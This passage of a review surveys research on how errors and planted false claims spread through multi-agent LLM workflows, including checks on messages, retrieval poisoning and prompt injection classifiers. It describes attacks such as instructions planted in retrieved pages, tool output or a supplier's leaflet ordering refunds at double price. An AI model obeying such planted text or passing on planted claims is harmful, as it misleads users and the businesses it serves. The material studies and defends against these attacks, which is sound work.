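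The reduction may also come mostly from differences between the models rather than from revision. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers equals the average for the first position in the chains, and LLaMA's equals the average for the third. The main runs therefore appear to have used the models in the same order every time. If LLaMA's answers generally score lower, the score would fall along the chain even if LLaMA ignored everything before it. Running the same models in different orders, or one model in every position, would separate the two explanations.

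The hallucination score varied more by topic than by a model's position in the chain. It averaged 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes, a wider gap than the one between the first and last models in a three-model chain. An average rate for the whole system hides such differences. The score is also an average over claims, so it does not give the probability that an answer contains at least one error and cannot be used as p in the independence formula.

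### Predicting a workflow from its parts

If steps influence one another, their separate failure rates are not enough to predict the result, but measurements of how each step responds to bad input might be. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose REPA, a method for making such measurements. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and a separate model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores cover factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. Because the researchers insert the errors themselves, the experiment measures how errors spread but not how often they arise.

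For each agent, the method fits two matrices to these paired runs. An assembly matrix describes how differences in the agent's sources combine into a difference in its input, and a response matrix describes how the difference in its input becomes a difference in its output:

output difference = response matrix × assembly matrix × source differences

To predict a new run, the program starts from the measured difference where the error enters and applies the matrices in the order in which the agents act. It unrolls any feedback loop into a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there is only one kind of difference, the policy passages in the refund workflow are off by 0.5, the draft node passes on 80 per cent of any difference it receives, and the review node passes on half. The predicted difference in the review is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the review node also reads the passages directly, and both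 sources count in full, that route adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of workflow built from Qwen2.5-14B and two models from 2026, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final output was predicted to respond to an error, then compared this ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, averaged 0.84 across the three models. A regression from the inserted error directly to the final output, ignoring the agents in between, averaged 0.47. The structure of the workflow is therefore of considerable help in predicting where errors will matter.

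The method was much less accurate at predicting the size of the differences. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression, on differences that run from 0 to 1. A developer could use the method to decide which workflow to worry about first, but not to calculate how many refunds will go wrong. Yu and colleagues also checked their scoring model against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found good agreement on factual errors and moderate agreement on hallucinations. However, they note that this check does not validate the older scores behind the predictions.

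Final accuracy depended heavily on where the error entered. Accuracy across the six workflows fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In a graph workflow, a false statement in a slot that many nodes read resembles the first case, and the other nodes have no clean copy to check it against.

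The same approach can help to locate a fault. Yu and colleagues disabled the functions of selected agents in workflows built from Qwen2.5-14B, then compared repair methods that could each restore the original role instructions of at most one agent. Their own method estimates how much of each agent's decline is explained by its upstream neighbours and repairs the agent with the largest unexplained decline. It raised accuracy from 0.17 to about 0.31, compared with 0.32 in the undamaged workflows. Repairing a random agent, the last agent or the agent whose behaviour had changed most gave lower accuracy. The test was favourable because working instructions already existed and only had to be restored. When an error arises on its own, repairing the agent may be harder than finding it.

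### Independent compounding as a null model

Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the assumption that errors compound independently is "a useful null model", or baseline for comparison, but that nobody has confirmed it as a law. They cite three findings. *Strained Coherence* reports that coding agents show measurable signs of trouble before they fail. Another study finds that coding agents often fail after locating the right part of a program, so failures cluster at one stage. In the third, Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop and rarely recovers, and these breakdowns show no clear connection with a full context window.

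The findings conflict with different assumptions in the formula. Failures that cluster at one stage show that risk varies between steps, which the formula can account for by using a different success rate for each step. Warning signs and loops are harder to reconcile with independence, because they mean that the state of a run affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues list warning signs among the cases that are worse than independence predicts. However, a warning sign shows only that failures are connected, and connected failures can also leave more runs without errors than the formula predicts.

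The survey's support for this judgement is thin by its own account. Its category for theory, limits and safety is the smallest of six, with 103 of the 1,547 papers, and one person did the sorting. Still, the experiment with running totals also supports the judgement. Turn accuracy was not constant, and in most of the models without trained reasoning it depended on earlier mistakes. The formula is most useful to a developer when its prediction is wrong, because whether it predicts more or fewer failures than were logged is a clue to which assumption is wrong.

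### Control flow in code or in the prompt

If risk does build up over a run, one response is to give the model fewer decisions. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. If a model decides what to do after every page, it may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas a loop in ordinary code visits all eight. Qi and colleagues argue that the risk of a wrong control decision compounds over a run, and that a better model slows this but doesn't stop it. They propose that code handle loops, branches and the order of steps, and call the model only for work that needs judgement.

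The argument holds even if the decisions are not independent, because taking a decision away from the model removes that decision's risk. But it applies only to decisions that code can make. Code can compare dates to check whether a kettle is less than twelve months old, but a person or a model has to interpret "no longer heats" before the workflow can choose the rule for faulty goods. Qi and colleagues accept that a model that directs itself may suit open-ended research and brainstorming.

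Their design also limits what each model call reads. When a call finishes, the calling function keeps a short summary and drops the intermediate work, whereas nodes in LangGraph read and write a common state. This should reduce exposure to earlier mistakes, except for any that survive in a summary. As evidence, Qi and colleagues report results on three parts of OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 93.5 per cent of the tasks in the Chrome browser, 80 per cent of those spanning several applications and all of those in the operating system. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 78.5, 60.2 and 91.7 per cent on those parts. But the two systems differ in more than what controls the loop, and Qi and colleagues did not test a version of their agent with only that changed, so the higher scores may be due as much to better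 tools or prompts.

By contrast, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, recommend putting the whole procedure in one prompt and letting the model follow it. They compared this with a LangGraph version of the same procedure on three customer-service tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both. In the graph, each call received only the current node's instructions, and whenever the procedure branched, an extra model call chose the next edge. Another model played the customer. Each design handled 200 conversations per task, and Claude scored them from 1 to 5 on five qualities. A score of 3 or less for task success counted as a failure.

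| Task | Failures, single prompt | Failures, graph | Model calls, single prompt | Model calls, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | 11.5% | 24% | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| Zoom support (14 nodes) | 0.5% | 9% | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | 5% | 17% | 10.0 | 17.3 |

The single prompt scored higher on all five qualities in all three tasks. Because Claude might favour text that Claude had written freely, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score every conversation again. On GPT-4.1's scores, the single prompt was significantly better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and the graph in none, although the two scored almost the same on how natural the conversations sounded. The single prompt cost 30 to 40 per cent more per conversation because every call included the whole procedure.

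Extra model calls explain only part of the graph's disadvantage. If each call in the insurance task carried the same risk in both designs, a failure rate of 5 per cent over 10 calls would rise to 8.5 per cent over 17.3 calls, about half the graph's observed rate. Dennis and colleagues attribute the rest to fragmented reasoning, since a model given only one node's instructions cannot take account of the whole procedure. That is plausible, but one of their examples does not support it well. They say the graph lost the fact that a travel customer's budget of €2,600 was per person, but in the published excerpt the simulated customer first calls it a total for four people and only later says it was per person.

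The result is narrower than the title suggests. The customers were simulated, and the agents only held conversations, without querying databases or paying claims. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that graphs may still help when a workflow uses tools and external systems, several different models, or weaker models. Their scores measure how well a conversation went, not whether the program would have blocked a forbidden step such as paying a claim before review.

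More importantly for the dispute, the experiment did not test control by code, because a model chose the branches in both designs. The graph kept the decisions that Qi and colleagues object to and added calls in which the model could get them wrong. The experiment also changed two things at once, dividing the procedure among nodes and hiding most of it from each call. Chen and colleagues regard how to divide credit between a model and the software around it as the most consequential open measurement problem in their field, and they found no controlled comparison that settles it.

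The two recommendations can be combined. The shop could give the draft node the complete refund procedure, so that the model has the context for its decision, and let code compare the dates and control the edge that leads to payment. A fair test would compare that version with a single prompt and with a graph with model-chosen branches, on a task where the agents actually carry out actions.

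## Experiments that plant one false claim in a workflow, and checks on messages between nodes

An error that arises by itself is hard to trace because nobody knows beforehand where it will appear. Researchers who plant a false claim know where it starts and can count the nodes that come to rely on it. Like inserting errors, as Yu and colleagues did, this method measures how far a false claim spreads but does not show how often one occurs.

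### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues, who also proposed the spread equation described earlier, ran experiments of this kind on six open-source frameworks. They built teams of three or four agents with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents passed work down a chain. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a supervisor gave tasks to workers and collected the results, a layout called a star. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read one shared conversation, a layout called a mesh. A developer can build any of these layouts in LangGraph, so the LangGraph results below describe a supervisor with three workers, not the framework in general.

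Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They wrote it into the standing instructions of the first agent, then counted how many agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting a claim if its output stated or implied the claim, or if its conclusion depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. In the refund workflow, a draft adopts the claim "the customer no longer wants the kettle" if it states it, or if it applies the 30-day rule without stating it, because that rule covers only unwanted goods.

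In five of the six frameworks, the notice reached every agent in every run. In LangChain, it reached an average of 89.2 per cent of agents, with wide variation between runs. The speed depended on the layout. The claim moved down the chains one agent at a time, reached the LangGraph workers as soon as the supervisor adopted it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three steps. Having a reviewer in the team did not reliably stop it. The first agent had the claim in its instructions, so it was expected to repeat it. The other agents' behaviour is more informative, because they saw the claim only in another agent's message and almost always accepted it.

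A second experiment inserted the claim into the team's work as a single message, as an outsider could. The teams worked on data analysis, competition mathematics and school science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and version of the message. When the message contained only the claim, fewer than 12 per cent of runs in most settings ended with an infected result, although MetaGPT reached 46.7 per cent on mathematics. Two other versions, worded to fit the workflow, spread far more. The table gives the average over both, along with the adoption probability β and the recovery rate δ that Xie and colleagues fitted to those runs.

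| Framework | Layout | Agents reached, claim in instructions | Runs infected, reworded message | β | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 96.1% | 0.985 | 0.002 |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 94.4% | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 99.7% | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 42.2% | 0.220 | 0.020 |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 98.6% | 0.363 | 0.002 |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 99.7% | 0.270 | 0.010 |

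CrewAI and LangGraph have the same layout but very different results, so layout alone does not determine the outcome. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how each framework coordinates and routes its agents, but they did not isolate the feature responsible. CrewAI's resistance is also limited, since the notice in the standing instructions reached all of its agents.

### What the fitted parameters add

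Recovery rates were close to zero, meaning that agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. The refund calculation above assumed that each later step has a 20 per cent chance of repairing an existing error. These runs don't support a figure that high for a claim that other agents keep repeating.

β in the spread equation should not depend on the layout, but the fitted values do. Xie and colleagues ran the same calibration task on each layout, using a meaningless codeword, five agents and 20 trials, and obtained a β of 0.92 for the chain, 0.67 for the star and 0.37 for the mesh. One likely reason is that the equation treats four agents repeating the same codeword as four independent chances of adoption. If their combined effect is smaller than that, the fitted β will be lower. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot measure β in one layout and use it to predict spread in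 another.

The equation also fits the message experiment only roughly. The mean squared error is 0.029, which corresponds to a typical gap of 17 percentage points between the predicted and observed share of infected agents.

### Supervisors, workers and late corrections

Xie and colleagues compared a claim planted at the supervisor with one planted at a worker in the two star layouts. On LangGraph, the supervisor's claim reached 100 per cent and the worker's 9.7 per cent. On CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 per cent. A worker's claim can reach the other workers only through the supervisor, which usually did not pass it on in these runs. One agent in a team of four is 25 per cent of the team, so if 9.7 per cent is a share of agents, the worker with the planted claim often failed to adopt it or never received a task.

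The refund workflow has no supervisor, but a slot in the shared state that many nodes read, such as the policy passages, can serve a similar function. Yu and colleagues' experiment with inserted errors is consistent with this.

Xie and colleagues also varied when the correction arrived. A correction at step two came after an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, one at step four after 2.9, and one at step six after 3.9. They take this as evidence of "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction. However, the measure only counts how much contaminated text had accumulated before the correction, and any delay would increase that. The results are a reason to check early, but they don't show that agents become harder to persuade.

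### A check on each claim

Xie and colleagues then placed an external check on the messages between agents. It leaves the layout alone and inspects each message before the next agent reads it. Suppose that the read node of the refund workflow has misrecorded the complaint, and the draft node sends this message to the review node: "Order 4471 was a kettle for £60. The customer no longer wants it. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, so it refuses the refund." The check handles it in four steps:

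1. Split. The program breaks the message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could verify separately. Here they include the price, the customer's reason and the 30-day limit.
2. Compare. A small model compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed. If the developer has entered the order and the customer's email as confirmed, the price follows from the order and passes. The customer's reason contradicts the email, so the check marks it false. The 30-day limit neither follows from the record nor contradicts it, so the check marks it doubtful.
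3. Verify. In the strict setting, the program looks for evidence on every doubtful claim and asks a model to judge it. Here it would fetch the refund policy and find that the 30-day limit applies only to unwanted goods. The balanced setting verifies doubtful claims only from influential agents, such as a supervisor or summariser. The light setting skips this step and forwards doubtful claims with a warning.
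4. Return or quarantine. Because one claim is false, the message does not go out. The draft node gets it back with the conflicting evidence, the customer's words "no longer heats", and a request to rewrite. If the false claim is still there after a fixed number of attempts, the check removes it and sends the rest. A claim that remains doubtful goes forward with a high-risk warning and stays out of the confirmed record.

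The record also stores where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it, so a developer can trace a bad refund to its source. The check depends on which claims enter the record as confirmed. If the shop had confirmed the read node's summary instead of the email, the check would have let "no longer wants it" through. It would then have blocked the message from a later node that went back to the email and wrote "no longer heats".

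For the comparison step, Xie and colleagues chose DeBERTa-v3-small, a compact model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. In a test on hand-labelled statements, mostly taken from the agents' logs, it wrongly passed 2.3 per cent of the unsupported statements, compared with 20.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The test was small, and the published percentages fit a set of 52 statements, 44 of them unsupported, so the difference would be one mistake against nine. On the same reading, the compact model classified only four of the eight supported statements as supported and would have treated the rest as doubtful or false. Flagging more statements in this way lowers the miss rate but requires more verification.

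### Self-review, a guardrail and control of transitions

Xie and colleagues compared their check with three other defences. In self-review, a prompt-only defence, each agent reviews and revises its own output before sending it. AGrail, a published guardrail that they adapted for messages between agents, checks each outgoing message against safety criteria and replaces an unsafe one with a placeholder. The third defence derives rules about which agent may act after which, and rejects or replans any step that breaks them.

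They ran all of these on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The table averages their results over the three frameworks, the three task types and the three versions of the message. "Infection avoided" is the share of runs whose final result was free of the planted claim. Token counts, a measure of how much text the models process, cover only the runs that ended safely.

| Defence | Infection avoided | Safe completion | Tokens (thousands) |
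|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32.3% | 31.7% | 12.7 |
| Message guardrail (AGrail) | 78.8% | 11.1% | 22.2 |
| Control of transitions | 76.3% | 16.3% | 17.5 |
| Claim check, light | 89.5% | 88.0% | 20.7 |
| Claim check, balanced | 92.9% | 91.2% | 30.8 |
| Claim check, strict | 94.2% | 92.6% | 56.3 |

The guardrail and the control of transitions avoided infection mostly by stopping the work. On LangGraph, with the reworded messages, these two defences avoided infection in up to 90 per cent of runs but left no usable result. Replacing a message with a placeholder removes the false claim along with everything else, so the next agent has nothing to work with. Both defences were designed for other purposes. The control of transitions follows a method for stopping an attacker who redirects a workflow, but a false claim can travel along legitimate edges.

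Tools that analyse a graph before deployment have the same limit. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts workflow graphs from four frameworks, including LangGraph, and checks whether a destructive tool is reachable or a human approval is missing between two sensitive steps. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, and missing approvals were common in the 18 workflows tested. In the refund workflow, such a tool could confirm that every route to the payment passes through the review node. Its stated scope excludes checking whether what the models write is true, so it could not tell whether the reviewer had read the right reason for the return.

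Self-review's average overstates how well it worked, because it includes the bare insertion, which seldom spread anyway. Self-review avoided infection in 85 per cent of runs with the bare insertion, but in only about 6 per cent with the reworded messages, and in 0.8 per cent with those messages on LangGraph. It may even have increased infections on LangGraph's data-analysis tasks, where the bare insertion infected 8.3 per cent of runs without a defence and 47.5 per cent with self-review, if both experiments counted infections in the same way. An agent that reviews its own output has the planted claim in its context and no outside evidence against it, so it has little basis for rejecting the claim.

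Self-review also used more tokens per safe result than the light claim check, nearly 42,000 against fewer than 24,000. Each self-reviewed run took less time and fewer tokens (about 101 seconds and 13,200 tokens, compared with 150 seconds and 20,800 tokens), but fewer than a third of those runs ended safely. The strict setting took 215 seconds and used well over twice as many tokens as the light one, for a gain of about five percentage points.

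Xie and colleagues removed parts of the check one at a time from the strict setting to find out which ones matter. When the check detected false claims but let the messages through, only 3.1 per cent of runs avoided infection, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. This detection-only version still used about 35,000 tokens per run, nearly five times as many as the undefended team. With blocking but no detection, 14.4 per cent of runs avoided infection. When the check judged and quarantined whole messages instead of single claims, 40 per cent did, but it removed useful content along with the false claims.

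### The figure of 89 per cent

Xie and colleagues state that their check prevents final infection in at least 89 per cent of runs across its settings. That figure is the average for the light setting, and it is raised by the third of runs that used the bare insertion, which rarely spread even without a defence. With the reworded messages only, the check prevented final infection in an average of 86 per cent of runs in the light setting and 93 per cent in the strict one.

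Results varied more between frameworks than between settings. AutoGen avoided infection in at least 90 per cent of runs throughout, but LangGraph with the light setting averaged 58.3 per cent for one version of the reworded message, including only 20 per cent on the data-analysis tasks. Stricter checking did not always help. On the science questions with the other reworded version, LangGraph avoided infection in 45 per cent of runs with the strict setting and 82.5 per cent with the light one. With 40 runs in each group, that gap is too large to put down to chance. Xie and colleagues offer the general explanation that frameworks coordinate and route messages differently, but this does not explain why a stricter check did worse on the same framework.

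The conditions were favourable in other ways. The check relied on a knowledge base prepared in advance, so the experiment assumes that the program can look up the truth. A shop's program can look up prices and policies, but not whether a particular kettle heats. The attacker planted one message at a fixed position and did not react to the check. Xie and colleagues leave attackers who adapt over several stages, or who tamper with tools, to future work. They name GPT-4o-mini and DeBERTa-v3-small as models used in the check but do not name the model behind the agents, so it is hard to judge whether the results carry over to the stronger models of late 2026.

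The experiment's fitted parameters suggest a further limit. On LangGraph, the light setting lowered β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the strict setting lowered it to 0.04. The share of agents infected at the end fell from 80 per cent to 18 and 4 per cent respectively. The check was also meant to raise the recovery rate, but the fitted rate went to zero. The spectral radius of a four-agent star is about 1.73, so even in the strict setting the claim grows by about 7 per cent a round in the model and would double roughly every ten rounds. This is not a forecast, because fits to such short runs cannot distinguish a recovery rate of zero from a small one. The experiment shows that the check slows a false claim, but a workflow that runs for hundreds of rounds would need its own test.

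### Planted numbers in a LangGraph pipeline

No other test described here repeats that experiment on the same frameworks. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) comes closest, with a chain of four nodes built in LangGraph for financial questions. A researcher node extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each node receives only the previous node's text. After the first node ran, a program altered two or three numbers per question, for a total of 346 across 140 questions. It shifted amounts of money by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

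The errors became harder to detect as they moved through the workflow. GPT-4o, auditing without access to the filings, flagged 72.0 per cent of them in the first node's output and 50.9 per cent in the final report. A wrong cost figure first appears on its own, then feeds into a growth rate, and then into a sentence explaining the growth. Stronger models did better on the first node's output, with Qwen3.5-397B flagging 87.0 per cent, but all the models had more trouble detecting false amounts of money than false percentages. A moderately wrong amount looks plausible. For example, a reviewer who sees a kettle recorded at £75 instead of £60 has no reason to suspect an error without also seeing the order.

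Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every node. One had no check, one checked the final report, and one checked the output of each node before the next node read it. The check was ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values and attached a correction to any that differed by more than 2 per cent.

| Version | Planted errors surviving | Reports free of them | Quality score (1 to 5) |
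|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| Check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| Check after each node | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its presence. However, the versions differed in more than placement, which they describe as the only difference. The check at the end could detect an error but not correct it, because no later node existed to receive the correction, so the error's survival rate was bound to stay close to that in the unchecked pipeline. The result agrees with the 3.1 per cent that Xie and colleagues found for detection without blocking, but it does not show that a late check is useless. A LangGraph developer could add an edge from the final check back to the analyst, and that version remains untested.

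The first check flagged 75.4 per cent of the planted errors, the second 51.7 per cent and the third 10.7 per cent. These rates appear to count all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had already removed. Only 24.6 per cent of the errors were still in the writer's text, so the third check caught about 43 per cent of what was left. That is still lower than the rate for raw figures, but Singh and Pawar's inference that nearly 90 per cent of errors are beyond recovery by the third check seems too pessimistic.

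The three checks also missed largely the same errors. All three missed 23.1 per cent of errors, only slightly fewer than the 24.6 per cent that escaped the first check. If their misses were independent, their individual miss rates would imply that only 10.6 per cent of errors escape all three. The checks used the same rule and the same reference values, so an error in an awkward format could pass all of them. These measured rates show the correlation between checks that is a risk in the probability models.

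Quality fell because, in about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the next node dropped the false value without using the correction, which left a gap in the report. False alarms don't explain the drop, since only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct number. Singh and Pawar propose giving the node the right value directly. They add that their quality score rises with fluency, whether or not the report's numbers are true. The result is also limited because the reference values came from a benchmark with known answers and none of the planted errors was small. An error of under 2 per cent would have passed every check.

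### Sceptical prompts, verifiers and human review

The evidence on prompt-only defences is more mixed than the self-review results suggest. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a prompt that tells agents to be sceptical, using Llama-3.3-70B in a group of three. On factual questions, the prompt's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. On ethical questions, when all three agents had received the misinformation, it raised accuracy from 43.0 to 53.5 per cent if the agents voted and from 47.4 to 59.6 per cent if they had to agree. A verifier did worse. With one of the three agents exposed, it made no difference on factual questions and lowered accuracy on ethical ones from 84.2 to 77.2 per cent. A verifier is only as reliable as the evidence it can check, and ethical questions have no equivalent of an order record to check against.

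Verification helped where a claim can be refuted by calculation. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent submits claims while it works, and a verifier checks them in the background. If the verifier refutes a claim, the agent receives a counterexample at its next call. On two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tries to finish without the verifier's approval has to continue, up to three times for each final claim. With the verifier, the agent solved more tasks in all three domains. In one mathematics problem, it first reached the same wrong value as an agent without the verifier, then corrected it after the refutation. The gains concern the agent's own mistakes, since nobody planted errors.

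*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tests a defence for a group of six agents that exchange answers for five rounds. The system checks claims against outside sources, gives less weight to unreliable agents, limits how far their output spreads and isolates the worst of them. Over 1,317 factual questions, the share of hallucinated claims fell from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent and factual accuracy rose from 81.2 to 86.7 per cent. Undefended groups did worst in networks with a few highly connected agents, which fits the results for supervisors and workers.

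Jamshidi also reports that the defence lowered the reproduction number, the average number of further adoptions that each false claim causes, from 1.08 to 0.81. A value below 1 should mean that false claims die out. But the amplification factor, the measure used above for chains of models, fell only from 1.34 to 1.08, so hallucination still grew slightly over the five rounds. The two measures capture slightly different things, and the amplification factor is the safer one for judging what a user would receive.

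Experiments that plant a false claim also need a baseline, because claims change as they pass through a workflow even when nobody interferes. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five stages that all used the same model, and repeated this with five models. The share of outputs equivalent to the original claim fell from 74.7 per cent after the first stage to 62.7 per cent after the fifth. A score for unsupported details rose from 0.207 to 0.311, but by less at each stage (0.051, 0.027, 0.016 and 0.010), so this kind of drift seems to level off. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), which injects bias into agents arranged in stars, chains, cycles and meshes, gets its baseline by comparing pairs of runs without injection to measure how often decisions differ anyway. An ordinary false claim needs this control because, unlike a codeword,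 an agent could produce it by accident.

A check can also send a doubtful decision to a person. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, divided appeals against refused medical treatment into typed steps such as retrieving, classifying, verifying and challenging, with coded rules that hold certain decisions for human review. On 11 cases, the system decided 91 per cent correctly, compared with 55 and 45 per cent for two designs that rely on prompts. None of its errors were silent, meaning that they took effect without a signal to a reviewer, whereas the prompted designs each made five or six silent errors. The test was very small, and one author designed both it and the system. A system that held every case for review would also make no silent errors, so the count means little without the number of correct decisions that were held.

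## Experiments on planted documents and checks on retrieved passages

Xie and colleagues wrote their false claim into an agent's instructions or sent it as a message. An outsider who can do neither may still be able to plant text in the documents a workflow retrieves, by publishing a web page or supplying a leaflet. The text can state a falsehood, for example that the shop refunds faulty kettles only within 30 days. It can also give an instruction, like the line in the supplier's leaflet about approving every claim at double the price. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval pipelines, classifies planted falsehoods as corpus poisoning and planted instructions as prompt injection.

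A planted instruction changes the model's task, whereas a false passage changes only the information the model uses. Given a false passage, the draft node still applies the refund policy, but with the wrong rule in it. This difference determines which checks can help, because a program that looks for commands is not designed to flag an ordinary-looking passage with a wrong number in it. Both attacks predate 2025. PoisonedRAG, published in 2024, planted five false passages for each target question, and researchers now use it mainly as a standard test for defences.

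### From the index to the answer

Planted instructions and false passages first differ at indexing, where a program can delete the parts of a page that a browser does not display. This removes hidden instructions but not false passages, which are ordinary visible text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of the web that found about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly 70 per cent of them in parts that are not displayed. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) tested cleaning on forum-style pages. Instructions in hidden elements stopped working, while visible ones worked almost as often as before. Cleaning also removed invisible characters that had garbled an instruction for the model, which raised that instruction's success from 1 of 109 pages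 to 35.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, measured the stages after indexing. Earlier tests of these attacks mostly used a "frozen context", in which the experimenters edit a document already in the model's input. Yin and colleagues instead edited the document in the database, rebuilt the index and ran the whole pipeline on shopping queries from Amazon. A retriever picked ten products. The language model Qwen3-8B then reranked them (a second, more careful sort), read the top five and recommended three. An attack succeeded if the recommendations included the title of the attacker's product.

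The table gives their results for products that the reranker had placed tenth before the attack, so the generator would not otherwise have read them. The figures are averages over a keyword retriever and an embedding retriever, with 200 queries each. The frozen version skips retrieval but keeps the reranker.

| Attack | Survives retrieval | Reaches the generator | Succeeds, full pipeline | Succeeds, frozen context |
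|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Model-written text (CORE-reason) | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Model-written text (CORE-review) | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| Model-written text (TAP) | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| Optimised strings of tokens (three attacks) | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Retrieval removed a fifth of the attacked documents on average. Adding text to a document changes the words and the embedding that the retriever compares with the query, so an edit meant to steer the model can also push the document out of the results. Tests with a frozen context leave out this loss, which is why the override instruction scores 43.5 per cent in those tests and 14.8 per cent in the full pipeline. CORE-reason is the exception. Its added text overlaps with the query, so the retriever ranked the document higher than before.

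The generator recommended the planted documents that reached it about as often as it did in the frozen context. It recommended 72 per cent of those with an override instruction and between 76 and 94 per cent of those with each of the three kinds of model-written text. A test that skips retrieval therefore gives a fair idea of what the model does with planted text it reads, but a poor idea of how often it will read that text. Yin and colleagues also describe the optimised strings as collapsing before they reach the generator, but these strings succeeded in under 3 per cent of cases with a frozen context too, so retrieval cannot be the main reason they fail.

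Reranking often helped the attacker. With the ten retrieved products held fixed, adding the reranker raised the attack's success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and passing on only five products reduced that increase by 4.6 points. A reranker built from a language model processes the planted text before the generator does, and the text can mislead both in the same way.

The loss of a fifth applies to documents that already ranked near the cutoff. When Yin and colleagues attacked products in sixth place instead of tenth, 88.5 per cent were still retrieved. Ghadamyari and Habibi planted instructions in the page that answered each question, and the retriever returned 986 of 1,000 such pages. In the shop, a doctored copy of the refund policy would come up every time a customer asked about refunds, but a leaflet about toasters with a planted line might never come up for a question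 about kettles. Yin and colleagues also tested only product search with one 8-billion-parameter model.

False passages seem to pass retrieval even more easily, because an attacker can write a new document to fit the question. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added five PoisonedRAG passages per target question to a database of 2.68 million documents, without access to the retriever. The pipeline fetched five passages per question, and 98 per cent of those fetched for the target questions were planted. With no defence, 88 per cent of the answers matched the attacker's.

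These experiments end at the model's answer or next action. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, planted an instruction in a tool's output, and Llama-3.1-70B then called the attacker's tool in 96.5 per cent of its well-formed runs. The effect on later nodes has to be inferred from Xie and colleagues, whose agents almost always accepted a claim that another agent had already adopted. A node that receives only the draft cannot inspect the original passage or trace it by file name. Tran and colleagues list tracing a bad answer back to its source as a separate defence, but it works only after the answer has been produced, and the shop would need to keep each passage's metadata in the shared state until the run ends.

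### Classifiers that look for instructions

An injection classifier reads a passage, sometimes together with the user's question, and labels it safe or hostile. Rai trained one with about half a billion parameters on synthetic examples. On a test set from the same generator, it caught 99.4 per cent of the planted instructions and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the harmless passages. But it caught only two of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG. Before training, the model had caught 14.3 per cent of them, so learning to recognise instructions seems to have made it less likely to flag anything else. Rai considers false passages outside the classifier's purpose and recommends a separate check on facts.

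Giving the classifier the question along with the passage helps in ambiguous cases. "Delete all previous output" is sound advice in a disk utility's manual but an attack in a news story. Rai built 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one passage and hostile in the other. The trained classifier labelled both correctly in 75 per cent of pairs, compared with 54 per cent for a public classifier from Protect AI and 17.5 per cent for a keyword filter. For most passages, though, the question made little difference. Without the question, the classifier still caught 98.7 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.8 per cent.

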